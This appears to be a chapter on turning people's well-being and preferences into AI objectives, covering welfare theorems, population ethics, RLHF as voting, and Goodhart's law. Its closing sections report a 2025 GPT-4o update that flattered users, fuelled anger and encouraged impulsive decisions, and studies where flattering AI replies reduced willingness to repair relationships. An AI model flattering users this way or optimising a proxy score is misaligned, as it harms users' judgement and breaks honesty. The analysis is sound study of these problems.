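Harsanyi also argued from the position of an observer who has an equal chance of being any member of society. If that society is Ana, Ben and Chloe, the observer can expect 6.67 under Design A and 6.33 under Design B. Rawls used a similar setup but concluded that people who don't know their own position would choose according to the worst position they might end up in, which leads to maximin.

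### What the theorem adds up

Sen objected that Harsanyi had added up the wrong thing. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities describe how people rank gambles, and the theorem does not show that these utilities measure well-being. *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (Weymark, 2012), a chapter first published in 1991, develops the objection in detail.

In the example of the two study assistants, suppose the ratings measure well-being exactly and all three users are somewhat cautious, so that each is indifferent between a certain 4 and an even chance of 3 or 6. The utility function u = 10 − 10/w, where w is the rating, fits this preference, because a rating of 4 has a utility of 7.5, the average of the utilities of 3 and 6 (6.67 and 8.33). Total utility is 24.96 for Design A and 25.08 for Design B. By Harsanyi's theorem, the company should choose B, even though A has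 the higher total well-being. So someone could accept all three of the theorem's premises and still be a prioritarian about well-being.

According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), economists who already rejected utilitarianism tended to endorse Sen's critique without examining it further, and those who used utilitarian methods made little effort to answer it. John Broome and Mathias Risse looked for an answer in measurement theory. Weymark agrees in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005) that they found a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but he does not think it gives utilitarianism the moral support it needs.

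Greaves defends Harsanyi differently, calling the dispute a "semantic storm in a teacup". The objection assumes that "well-being" already refers to a definite quantity, which utilities might fail to match. She argues that before decision theory it did not. Bentham and Mill could say that one life was better for a person than another, but the meaning of their words did not determine how much better, and such a ranking can reasonably be turned into a scale in several ways. Harsanyi picked one of these scales and showed that the utilitarian formula is correct on it.

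Her reply seems right about Bentham, but it is less helpful to a company that has already chosen its scale. If the company measures well-being by life satisfaction, it has a definite quantity, and Harsanyi's theorem gives it no reason to maximise the sum. To rely on the theorem, it has to collect its users' choices between gambles and accept that their caution will affect the result. In either case it needs another way to compare people's well-being, because the theorem does not determine how many of Ana's units equal one of Chloe's.

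### When a choice affects who exists

In the example so far, the same three people exist whichever design the company chooses, but many decisions also affect how many people there will be. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, gives the example of software that helps a hospital allocate money and doctors' time and has to trade off length of life, quality of life and fertility.

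Suppose that well-being runs from −100 to 100, that 0 is neutral, and that a system can bring about one of two populations.

| Population | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people at 80 | 80,000 | 80 |
| 100,000 people at 1 | 100,000 | 1 |

A system that maximised total well-being would choose the 100,000 people, whose lives are barely worth living. In 1984 Derek Parfit gave the name "Repugnant Conclusion" to the general claim that, for any population of very well-off people, some larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better.

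Ranking populations by total well-being also leads to a worse result, which Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion. A population of 1,000 people in torment at −80 and 200,000 people at 1 has a total of 120,000, so it also ranks above the 1,000 people at 80, whose total is 80,000.

Maximising the average avoids both results, but it has a serious fault of its own. Suppose the system starts with the 1,000 people at 80 and must choose between adding 100 people with excellent lives at 70 and adding one person in agony at −100. It would add the person in agony, because that lowers the average only to 79.8, whereas adding the 100 people lowers it to 79.1.

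Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson proposed subtracting a fixed "critical level" from each person's well-being before adding. With a critical level of 2, each life at 1 counts as −1, so the 1,000 people at 80 have the far higher total. But Arrhenius shows in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions* (1999) that this rule can favour adding people who suffer over adding people whose lives are worth living. With a critical level of 10, ten people at 5 contribute 10 × (5 − 10) = −50, while one person at −10 contributes −10 − 10 = −20, so the rule ranks adding the one person above adding the ten.

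### A theorem about populations

These failures are not due to a lack of ingenuity. Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a series of theorems which show that no ranking of populations can satisfy certain sets of plausible conditions. Eckersley presents the simplest, which has four:

- **Quality.** There is some population of equally and very well-off people that is at least as good as any population, of any size, whose lives are barely worth living.
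- **Dominance addition.** Making everyone in a population better off while adding people whose lives are worth living does not make things worse.
- **Inequality aversion.** If a group is well off, and a sufficiently large second group is badly off, it is at least as good for everyone to share the same level somewhere between the two, even if that level is only just above the lower one.
- **Egalitarian dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than everyone in the other, that population is better.

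In this example, the population that the quality condition requires is 1,000 people at welfare level 80, and a life at any level from 1 to 3 is barely worth living. The example uses four populations.

| Population | Who is in it | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1,000 people at 80 | 80,000 | 80 |
| Q | 1,000 people at 81 and 99,000 at 1 | 180,000 | 1.8 |
| R | 100,000 people at 2 | 200,000 | 2 |
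| S | 100,000 people at 3 | 300,000 | 3 |

1. Q is at least as good as P, by dominance addition. The original people are better off, and the new ones have lives worth living.
2. R is at least as good as Q, by inequality aversion. The 1,000 lose a great deal, but 99,000 people gain and everyone is equal. (If 99,000 is too few to satisfy the condition, a larger number will do, and R and S grow to match.)
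3. S is better than R, by egalitarian dominance.
4. P is at least as good as S, by the quality condition.

The first three steps make S better than P, and the fourth makes P at least as good as S. Together, the four steps imply that S is better than itself. Each step compares only two populations and looks reasonable, as each majority did in the vote on new features.

Every rule that produces a ranking has to contradict at least one step in the circle. Total well-being rises from P to S, so a system that maximised it would contradict step 4. Average well-being and maximin both rank Q far below P, which contradicts step 1. A rule that counted only the well-being of the best-off people would contradict step 2.

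Arrhenius notes that economists escape Arrow's theorem by allowing comparisons of well-being between people, but that the theorems about populations apply once such comparisons are possible. Learning the objective from human judgements doesn't avoid the problem either because, as Eckersley points out, a learned score that ranks every outcome must violate one of the theorems' conditions, whether or not anyone chose which.

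### Which step to give up

Some philosophers, including J. L. Mackie, R. M. Hare, Torbjörn Tännsjö and Jesper Ryberg, reject step 4 and accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Tännsjö thinks ordinary lives are much closer to barely worth living than people like to believe, so a huge population at that level need not be miserable. How convincing this is depends partly on where the neutral point falls on a 0 to 10 life-satisfaction scale. If it is 5, a life barely worth living is one rated just over 5, and many people who seem to be doing reasonably well give that answer. If it is 1.3, a life just above it sounds bleak.

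A person can accept the Repugnant Conclusion and still reject the Very Repugnant Conclusion. They could think that suffering matters more than happiness, and so deny that any number of mildly good lives could make up for 1,000 people in torment. Arrhenius anticipated this view and proved his 2011 theorem using a condition close to the denial of the Very Repugnant Conclusion. People who accept only the Repugnant Conclusion therefore still have to give up another of the theorem's conditions.

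Others reject dominance addition because the 99,000 people in Q are so much worse off than the original 1,000. Arrhenius regards related principles as controversial, and his 1999 theorem does not use them. One of the conditions he uses instead is that adding people with good lives is at least as good as adding people with bad ones. This condition is much harder to deny, but the average and critical-level rules both violate it.

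Another of his 1999 conditions implies that large enough benefits to people already well off can outweigh making one slightly bad life slightly good. Knutsson denies that population ethics is exceptionally difficult, and argues that people find its theories unsatisfactory because of background beliefs they needn't hold, such as the belief that some people's happiness can counterbalance other people's suffering. Someone who gives up this belief can reject the 1999 condition, but must then say that one person's mild suffering outweighs any amount of happiness in others.

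A less familiar reply is that well-being is not like points on a single scale. Perhaps the best lives contain something that no number of small improvements to poor lives can make up for. Step 2 then loses its appeal, because the 1,000 people give up a kind of good that the 99,000 never receive. Its defenders must explain where between 81 and 2 that good disappears, if each step down is slight.

Another reply is that some populations are not comparable. This cannot rescue all four conditions as they stand, since each requires a definite verdict. Leaving only step 4 open would not be enough, because the first three steps already imply that S is better than P. Eckersley proves that at least two steps must stay undecided, and he would build that uncertainty into an AI system's objective. This is the most honest of the four replies, but a system still has to act when it cannot rank the options.

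The disagreement may matter less in practice than in theory. Choosing a climate policy affects how many people will live and which ones, so it seems to require a way of ranking populations. In *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics*, Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020) argue that, given the facts, all the rival rules may recommend the same policy. A designer could check each decision by applying several rules and seeing whether they agree. As with theories of well-being, though, the agreement may not extend to the unusual options that a wide search turns up.

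### Whose well-being counts

Every rule in this section assumes that the people to be counted have already been chosen. A company that trains its system on users' ratings makes this choice without discussing it, because it counts only people who exist, use the product and submit ratings. Eckersley warns that pooling the preferences of existing people may commit a system to the view that the future matters only as far as those people care about it.

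One way to defend leaving future people out is to say that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Parfit challenged this view with a case in which a government can either use up its country's resources or conserve them. The choice affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after two centuries entirely different people will exist under the two policies. If the country uses up its resources, those people will have well-being at 2, and if it conserves them, other people will have well-being at 7. The people at 2 cannot complain that conservation would have made them better off, because they would never have been born. Most people still think there is something wrong with using up the resources.

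Another option is to include future people but give them less weight. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a WELLBY a hundred years from now counts for about a twentieth of one today. If the future is long, though, its people will vastly outnumber those alive now. A system that gave everyone equal weight and maximised total well-being could then justify almost any sacrifice by the present generation for a small but lasting improvement.

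The question is different for animals, since many of them are alive now. A hedonist who thinks that hens feel pain has no obvious reason to leave them out. Bentham, who added up pleasures, thought that a creature counts if it can suffer, and Peter Singer has argued for giving its interests the same consideration as similar human ones. In theories that make well-being depend on knowledge or life plans, hens can have less of it, and some philosophers hold that a human life can go better or worse in ways that matter more than the ways an animal's life can.

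Suppose an AI system orders food for a canteen. Buying eggs from caged hens saves money and raises the well-being of 300 customers by 0.1 each, a total of 30. It lowers the well-being of 100 hens by 2 each, a total of 200. If a point of a hen's well-being counts for more than 0.15 of a person's, buying the caged eggs is the worse choice. Nobody knows how to measure that ratio well, because a hen can't rate its life. Including the hens would affect the other rules differently. Under maximin, the worst-off hen would probably decide the outcome, and under majority voting the customers would win by 300 to 100. Leaving the hens out avoids the measurement, but in a system that adds up well-being, it has the same effect as setting the ratio to zero.

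## Learning the objective from people's choices

A social welfare function requires a number for each person's well-being, and companies that train language models seldom have these numbers. They show people two replies to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a single scoring function to everybody's answers. They then train the model to write replies that score highly. The fitting step in this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), applies a rule for combining different people's preferences, even though the method seems to avoid choosing one.

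### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is usually a neural network that takes a prompt and a reply and returns one number, r. To fit it, designers generally assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and makes the chance that someone prefers the first of two replies depend on the difference between their scores:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent. Adding 10 to every score does not change the probabilities.

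Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each choice adds a penalty of ln(1 + e^−d), where d is the preferred reply's score minus the rejected reply's score. The penalty is 0.13 if the preferred reply scores 2 points higher and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. After many thousands of comparisons, the network can also score replies that nobody has judged.

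Designers then train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that, ideally, a reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(tr), where r is the reply's score and t sets how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose a study assistant was equally likely to give a hint or a finished answer, and the hint scores ln 2 (about 0.69) higher. Hints become twice as likely as answers when t is 1, and 32 times as likely when t is 5, so a modest difference in scores can lead the model to give the same kind of reply almost every time.

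### What a choice records

Each comparison records one person's judgement of two pieces of text, usually just after reading them. If Chloe prefers the hint, the company learns that she thought it was the better reply, but not whether she understood more algebra a month later or had more time for her friends. Often someone other than the user makes the judgement. A paid annotator who compares two replies to Leo, for example, has no stake in how he spends his evenings.

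*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies three assumptions behind using such data: that each person has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining the answers of people who disagree recovers the true signal. The paper argues that these hold to varying degrees. An annotator may have a firm view about insults, a passing one about bullet points, and none about two paraphrases, but the task records the same kind of choice each time. Annotators can also choose a reply because it flatters them. Even a firm preference may not match well-being, as Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues found when they asked people about both.

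### Pooling as a vote

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each compare the two study assistants and choose the one under which they rated their lives higher. Ana chooses Design A, and the other two choose Design B. A single reward model fits these choices best when

1 / (1 + e^−d) = 2/3, so d = ln 2 ≈ 0.69,

where d is Design B's lead. The model therefore favours B, although the ratings add up to 20 for A and 19 for B. The company has held a majority vote and recorded the result as a score.

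People are less consistent than this, which helps a little. Suppose each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with the difference between her two ratings as the log-odds of her choice. Ana then picks A 95 per cent of the time, while Ben and Chloe each pick B 73 per cent of the time. Design B wins 50.3 per cent of all comparisons, so it stays barely ahead. If the users were noisier, so that only half the difference in ratings counted, B would win 47.6 per cent and the learned model would correctly rank A higher. Noise helps because people with weak preferences often choose the option they rated lower, while people with strong preferences seldom do. But the logistic curve flattens, so a three-point preference never counts for three times as much as a one-point preference.

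With more than two options, the pooled score follows a different voting rule, the Borda count. An option's Borda count here is the average probability that a person prefers it to another option. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that the learned scores rank options this way when there is "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's answers but that the reward model cannot see, such as who is answering. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a model flexible enough to give each option any score. Halpern and colleagues trace the mathematics to much earlier work by Ernst Zermelo and credit the 2023 paper with restating it for RLHF. Much of the recent work on pooled feedback builds on that restatement.

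Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. If 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit of utility from reading about it and 20 per cent gain 10, the average user gains 1.2. But users choose other content over this information in four comparisons out of five, so the information scores 1.39 lower and the chatbot learns to leave it out.

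If the company had asked for ratings and fitted the scores by ordinary least-squares regression, it would have recovered the average utility of 1.2, provided the ratings were accurate and comparable. Comparisons can't recover average utility in general, however many there are. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that any method that turns such comparisons into one set of scores will misrank average utilities for some population. They also found a case in which the majority prefers the option with the higher average in every pair, but the pooled scores still rank the options differently.

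Pooling people's choices works when their departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. Giving little weight to extreme preferences is also sometimes good, because a system that served whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

The Borda count also depends on which replies people compare, and language models produce many near-copies. Suppose the set contains one hint and three versions of a finished answer, and all three users find the second and third versions slightly worse than the first. The hint beats each version two times out of three, so its Borda count is 0.67. The first version beats the hint only one time in three, but it always beats the other two versions, so its count is (1/3 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.78. Adding the near-copies puts the finished answer ahead, although no user's preference between it and the hint has changed. Halpern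 and colleagues expect this problem to grow as models write more fluent paraphrases.

Designers can at least find out where judges disagree. Distributional preference learning, the method introduced in the 2023 paper by Siththaranjan and colleagues, assigns each reply a range of scores instead of one. They tested it on a dataset in which some annotators had picked the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one, without telling the model which criterion each choice reflected. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply for 25 per cent of a set of prompts written to trick chatbots. Scoring each reply by the bottom of its range reduced this to 13 per cent in one version of the method, with 66 per cent accuracy at judging helpfulness, against 68 per cent for the ordinary model. This is a useful safeguard, but it is also a rule for settling disagreements. It resembles maximin,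 since a reply scores badly if even a few judges would strongly object to it.

### How much the vote can lose

For the two study assistants, the mistake is small. The best design has an average rating of 6.67 and the one that wins the vote has 6.33, a ratio of 1.05. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how large this ratio can become. They define a method's distortion as

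the best achievable average utility / the average utility the method achieves,

for whichever population makes the ratio largest.

The analysis assumes that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and can meaningfully be averaged across people. Each person chooses according to her own Bradley–Terry model, in which a number β multiplies the difference in utility between the options. When β is large, people nearly always choose the option that is better for them. The analysis considers one prompt at a time and lets the number of comparisons grow without limit, so none of the loss comes from too little data.

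If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

They proved that the square of this number is an upper bound for standard RLHF, as long as nothing limits how far the model can move from its original behaviour.

| β | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF |
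|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

An example with β = 5 shows where the loss comes from. One reply is worth 1 to a fifth of users and nothing to the rest. Every other reply is worth 0.1 to the rest and nothing to that fifth. The special reply therefore has an average utility of 0.2, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. But the special reply wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, because a few people nearly always choose it and many lean slightly against it. The other replies tie with one another. A small adjustment makes every comparison exactly even, so the data cannot identify the special reply. A method that has to guess among many replies will usually miss it and choose one whose average utility is lower by a factor of about 2.5.

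Standard RLHF does much worse when there is a limit on how far the model may move from its original behavior. In one of Gölz and colleagues' examples, people compare two replies, a and b, mostly against a third reply, c, that the original model hardly ever writes. Most people like c best and get a little from a, while a tiny minority loves b. Both a and b usually lose to c, but b loses slightly less often because of that minority, so it gets the higher score. The model can't move far enough to write c regularly, so it ends up writing b, which is worth nothing to almost everyone. In cases like this, distortion grows exponentially with β, and for some ways of choosing the pairs it has no upper limit. The example depends on people comparing replies unlike those the model normally writes. How badly RLHF can do when people compare replies typical of the model is still an open question.

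Nash learning from human feedback does not give each reply a single score. It finds a mixture of replies that no other permitted mixture would beat more than half the time. Ana, Ben and Chloe's votes on quizzes, summaries and reminders formed a cycle, so no feature beat both of the others, and Nash learning would choose each with a probability of one third. Gölz and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee lower distortion than Nash learning does, however the company chooses the pairs and however tightly it limits the model.

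This is a strong argument for Nash learning as protection against the worst populations, but it doesn't show how large the typical loss is. That loss might be as small as the study assistants' 5 per cent. With only two options, Nash learning also picks the one that wins the vote, so the company would still get Design B.

### Recovering the average by assuming more

Since comparisons alone can't identify average utility, later work adds assumptions about how people differ. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) assumes that disagreement is symmetric, so that for everyone who likes a reply 2 units more than average, someone else likes it 2 units less than average. The majority in each pair then prefers the reply with the higher average utility. Standard fitting can still rank the replies wrongly, because it gives less influence to people with firm preferences. In a simplified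 setting, a user's weight is the average of p(1 − p), where p is her chance of choosing one of the two replies. Someone equally likely to choose either reply gets a weight of 0.25, and someone who chooses the same reply 95 per cent of the time gets about 0.05.

The sign estimator replaces the usual penalty with one that depends only on whether the scores agree with each choice, however far apart the scores are. Aouad and colleagues tested it on simulated people modelled on real ones, without requiring symmetry. Its scores disagreed with the population's true average preference on 8 per cent of pairs, compared with 12 per cent for standard fitting.

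The sign estimator needs little new engineering, but its assumption fails when a minority has much more at stake than the majority. Aouad and colleagues describe a population in which most people slightly favour an option and the rest strongly oppose it. If 70 per cent gain 1 unit and 30 per cent lose 4, the average change is −0.5, yet the option wins 52 per cent of comparisons. Standard fitting chooses the option, and so would the sign estimator, because the estimator follows the majority. The Pell Grant has the same pattern.

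*Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026; first appeared October 2025) describes each reply by d features, such as brevity or warmth, and each person by the weight she gives to each feature. Her utility from a reply is the sum of its features, each multiplied by her weight for it. People are assumed to rank replies truthfully and without noise, so their rankings lack the Bradley–Terry randomness that could indicate how strongly they feel. Under these assumptions, the distortion of the best randomised rule grows with the square root of d, while that of the best rule without randomness grows at a rate somewhere between d² and d³.

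These bounds don't depend on the number of replies, so adding paraphrases can't worsen them, even though a model could write billions. But a language model may describe text with thousands of features, and the square root of 2,500 is 50. Ge and colleagues also require each person's weights to add up to 1, which they describe as giving all voters equal influence. This rule is defensible for voting, but it excludes by assumption much of the difference in stakes between the poor student and the rich one.

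### When raters try to steer the result

All these methods treat people's answers as honest, but labellers can manipulate a pooled reward model by answering dishonestly, just as voters can manipulate a Borda count. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a training method as strategy-proof if no labeller can expect to get a model she likes better by misreporting her preferences, whatever the other labellers do. The paper's own method, the Median-of-MLEs, meets only a weaker version of this definition, which allows a small gain from misreporting.

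Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, look for rules under which nobody gains by lying, again assuming that utility is a weighted sum of features. Under one rule, people vote separately on each decision the system will face, and only the direction of each vote counts, so exaggerating doesn't add votes. Under another, the designers pick one person at random and build the system that is best for her, so exaggerating doesn't improve anyone's chance of being picked.

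Both rules achieve this by ignoring how much each person has at stake compared with others. The company would get Design B from the separate votes, and two times out of three from the random draw, which would have an average total rating of 19.3. Wojtowicz and colleagues also derive rules that maximise total utility while limiting the harm to any person or group, but those require the designers to know the size of people's gains and losses.

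### Guarantees for groups

A system can do well on average and still serve a minority badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) starts from the fact that a chatbot with user accounts can treat people differently. For example, two equally common types of user might each value a different one of two replies at 1 and the other at 0. Any single policy for everybody then averages 0.5, while a system that recognises the types can average 1.

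The GLHF method takes a list of groups that may overlap, such as students and people over sixty, and needs only one comparison from each user. With enough data, it gives every group on the list Gölz and colleagues' best guarantee at the same time, measured against the best single policy for that group. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite reply and the system is free to give it, that group's distortion approaches 1. The number of comparisons needed rises slowly with the number of groups but quickly as the smallest group shrinks.

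Brodkey and colleagues tried the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They gave it one simulated comparison per person and measured the result with held-out ratings. The worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Real ratings make this more convincing than a purely simulated test, though a chatbot's possible replies are far more numerous and varied than four coffees. The designers also have to list the right groups beforehand. Dividing students by age and subject, for example, would not protect those who need the Pell Grant.

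### Models that score well-being directly

Designers can also ask people which situation is better to be in, rather than which reply they prefer. For *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), workers wrote pairs of scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for the person described. Other workers ranked them again, and the researchers discarded sets on which people substantially disagreed. The researchers then trained language models to score each scenario and tested whether the more pleasant one scored higher. This test checks only the order of the scenarios, so a good result wouldn't show that the differences between scores were meaningful. It also wouldn't show how a model handles a question like Leo's, on which reasonable people disagree, because the researchers had removed the disputed cases.

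The AI Safety Book presents the trolley-problem scores as an estimate of well-being, but the same model rated touching a coin to a charger's prongs as worse than pulling the lever, which kills one person. This ranking makes more sense if the scores estimate how unpleasant each event would be for the narrator, which is what the model was trained to predict. A system that used these scores to measure everyone's well-being would omit the well-being of the person killed.

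*How Would The Viewer Feel?* (2022) extends the idea to video, using people's reports of their emotional responses to clips. These reports describe the viewer's feelings, and a clip of someone falling off a ladder may amuse viewers even though the fall was bad for the climber. The AI Safety Book describes both kinds of model as promising but still limited to specific domains. They get closer to well-being than a reward model for replies does, because the judges are thinking about someone's experience. But the models learn what people expect a moment to feel like, and people's predictions about their own lives are often wrong. To learn how situations turn out, researchers would need reports from people who had lived through them, preferably some months later.

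### Collecting more than a choice

If the company knows only that Design B won by two votes to one, it has no way to tell whether Ana would lose three points or a hundredth of a point. Asking for ratings would supply that information, but the company would again have to deal with people using the scale differently, and people could gain by exaggerating. If Chloe, who prefers Design B, reports 2 for Design A instead of 4, A's total drops from 20 to 18, one point below B's, and B wins.

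*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proposes asking people how much they would pay for the better reply, since five dollars is worth five times as much as one. The paper assumes that a dollar adds the same utility however much money someone has, which is hard to accept in the Pell Grant example. Suppose poor students would pay $20 to see the information and rich students would pay $6 to avoid it. If 20 per cent of users are poor and 80 per cent are rich, the average value of including the grant is −$0.80 per user. The chatbot would leave it out again, this time because the students who need it have less money to offer.

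Repeated comparisons can reveal how strong a preference is without asking the person to rate it. If Ana chooses Design A in 19 of 20 trials, the Bradley–Terry model puts her preference at ln 19, or about 2.9, close to the true difference of 3 in her ratings. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many repetitions are enough to rank options by average utility, and notes that a platform may struggle to get them from any one user even when it has many users. Strong preferences take the most repetitions to measure. Someone with a true difference of 3 would choose the same way in all 20 trials 38 per cent of the time, and would then look the same as someone with a difference of 10. People also remember their earlier answers, and a careful person is consistent even about things that matter little to her, so the model would overestimate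 the strength of her preferences.

To use repetitions, the company has to know which answers came from the same person, and to protect groups, it has to know who belongs to them. Brodkey and colleagues' method requires this information both when training the system and when using it. They suggest that custom instructions, settings and a chatbot's memory of past conversations could supply it. An AI college adviser designed to serve poor students well would have to ask about family income or infer it from what students type. Some students would rather not say, and a student who knew that the answer changed the advice would have a reason to lie.

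## Checking what happens when a system optimises the measure

However a company collects its data, it ends up training a system to raise a score. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once a government relies on them to control the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular form: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. A life-satisfaction rating may reflect people's lives fairly well until a system starts searching for whatever raises it.

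### When the objective leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when this does serious harm. Their result concerns objectives that leave out something people value. Suppose Chloe has 10 free hours a week to divide between study, x, and friends, y, and the true value of her week is

V = ln x + ln y.

Her study assistant is scored only on x.

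| Study, x | Friends, y | True value, V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 7 | 3.04 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 |

At first the assistant helps Chloe, because she was studying too little. Past five hours, each extra hour of study is worth less than the hour with friends it replaces, but the assistant's score keeps rising. As y approaches zero, ln y falls without limit, and so does V. A company that checked on Chloe only in the early weeks would see both her score and her life improve, and might conclude that the measure was sound.

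Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove this for any number of goods. They assume that more of each good is better, that resources are limited, and that the system raises its score as high as possible. The result also depends on two further conditions.

The first condition is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. (Formally, for any given value, the feasible states with at least that value form a compact set.) This condition fails if an hour of study is always worth exactly as much as an hour with friends, because V would then be x + y, which would stay at 10 however the assistant divided the week.

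The second condition is that at least one omitted good can fall low enough to do great damage. If V were √x + √y, the week Chloe started with would be worth 4, the balanced week 4.47, and the week with no friends 3.16. She would end up worse off, but only by a limited amount.

Their example is a content feed whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is very hard, so the designers train the system only on revenue and engagement quality. True value is the sum of all four, and users' limited attention caps the sum of their squares at 100. Suppose the four start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, a total of 16. As the system raises the first two, the total rises to 20, with all four at 5. If none can go below zero, the total then falls to about 14.1, with diversity and community well-being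 both at zero.

One remedy is to stop the system from changing anything the objective omits, but the designers would need to know what they had omitted. Another is to revise the objective as circumstances change. More study is the right target when Chloe studies for one hour, but not when she already studies for five. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular revision can guarantee improvement if people always target the goods that matter most at that moment, the system doesn't waste resources, and it changes things slowly enough for people to react. This depends on someone noticing when friendships start to suffer.

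### Facebook and GPT-4o

In January 2018, when Facebook began ranking posts by "meaningful social interactions", Mark Zuckerberg wrote that he expected people to spend less time on the site but to find that time more valuable. Internal documents that the Wall Street Journal published in 2021 show that the company measured these interactions by giving a like one point, a reshare five and a substantial comment thirty.

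People write long comments when they are angry as well as when they are fond of each other. Facebook's own researchers reported that publishers and political parties were shifting towards outrage because it now reached more people. One Polish party's social media team estimated that negative posts had risen from half of its output to 80 per cent. When staff proposed in 2020 to stop boosting posts likely to be reshared in long chains, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but, according to an internal note, would not launch it if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions, by which he meant the metric rather than what the company had adopted it to protect.

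These memos describe what people posted but don't show how users' lives changed. The best separate evidence is a trial by Hunt Allcott and colleagues, who paid a randomly chosen group of Americans to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. The effect is small and comes from leaving Facebook altogether during an election season, so it can't show whether the new ranking was better or worse than the old one.

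On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. It started withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

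The update had passed OpenAI's usual tests. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in a controlled comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. Because OpenAI had changed several things at once, it is unclear from its account how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But a company that treats users' approval as a sign that they benefit has no reason to stop a launch like this.

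### What people like and how they fare

Experiments have since shown that people do reward flattery that is bad for them. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) had people consider conflicts with others, including real ones from their own lives. Those who received flattering replies from an AI model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as better, trusted the model more and were keener to use it again. The experiments measured people's intentions but did not track whether they later repaired their relationships.

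Data from actual use show a similar pattern. Anthropic examined about 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models from one week in December 2025 for signs that the chatbot was weakening users' judgement. It found no meaningful risk in the vast majority. Where there was a risk, users at first rated the conversations positively, The Decoder reports. Anthropic also found that ratings dropped below normal when users appeared to have acted on Claude's value judgements or decisions in ways they might regret. But people who had adopted false beliefs kept rating their conversations highly, so even a later rating would not have revealed the harm to them.

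Acting on advice is a stronger sign of approval than a thumbs-up, but it doesn't guarantee a benefit either. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 2,302 people in the UK, some of whom spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. Three quarters of that group said they had followed its advice, but two to three weeks later their well-being was no better than that of people who had only chatted casually with the model. A company could therefore report a 75 per cent success rate for advice that had no measurable effect on well-being. The trial doesn't show that advice is useless, because one conversation is a small intervention and the control group also talked to an AI.

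This kind of use is common enough to matter. People asked for personal guidance in roughly 6 per cent of a random sample of a million Claude conversations, according to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*.

Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) studied loneliness in a longer trial, asking 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. Voice seemed at first to protect people slightly from loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversation slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended conversation.

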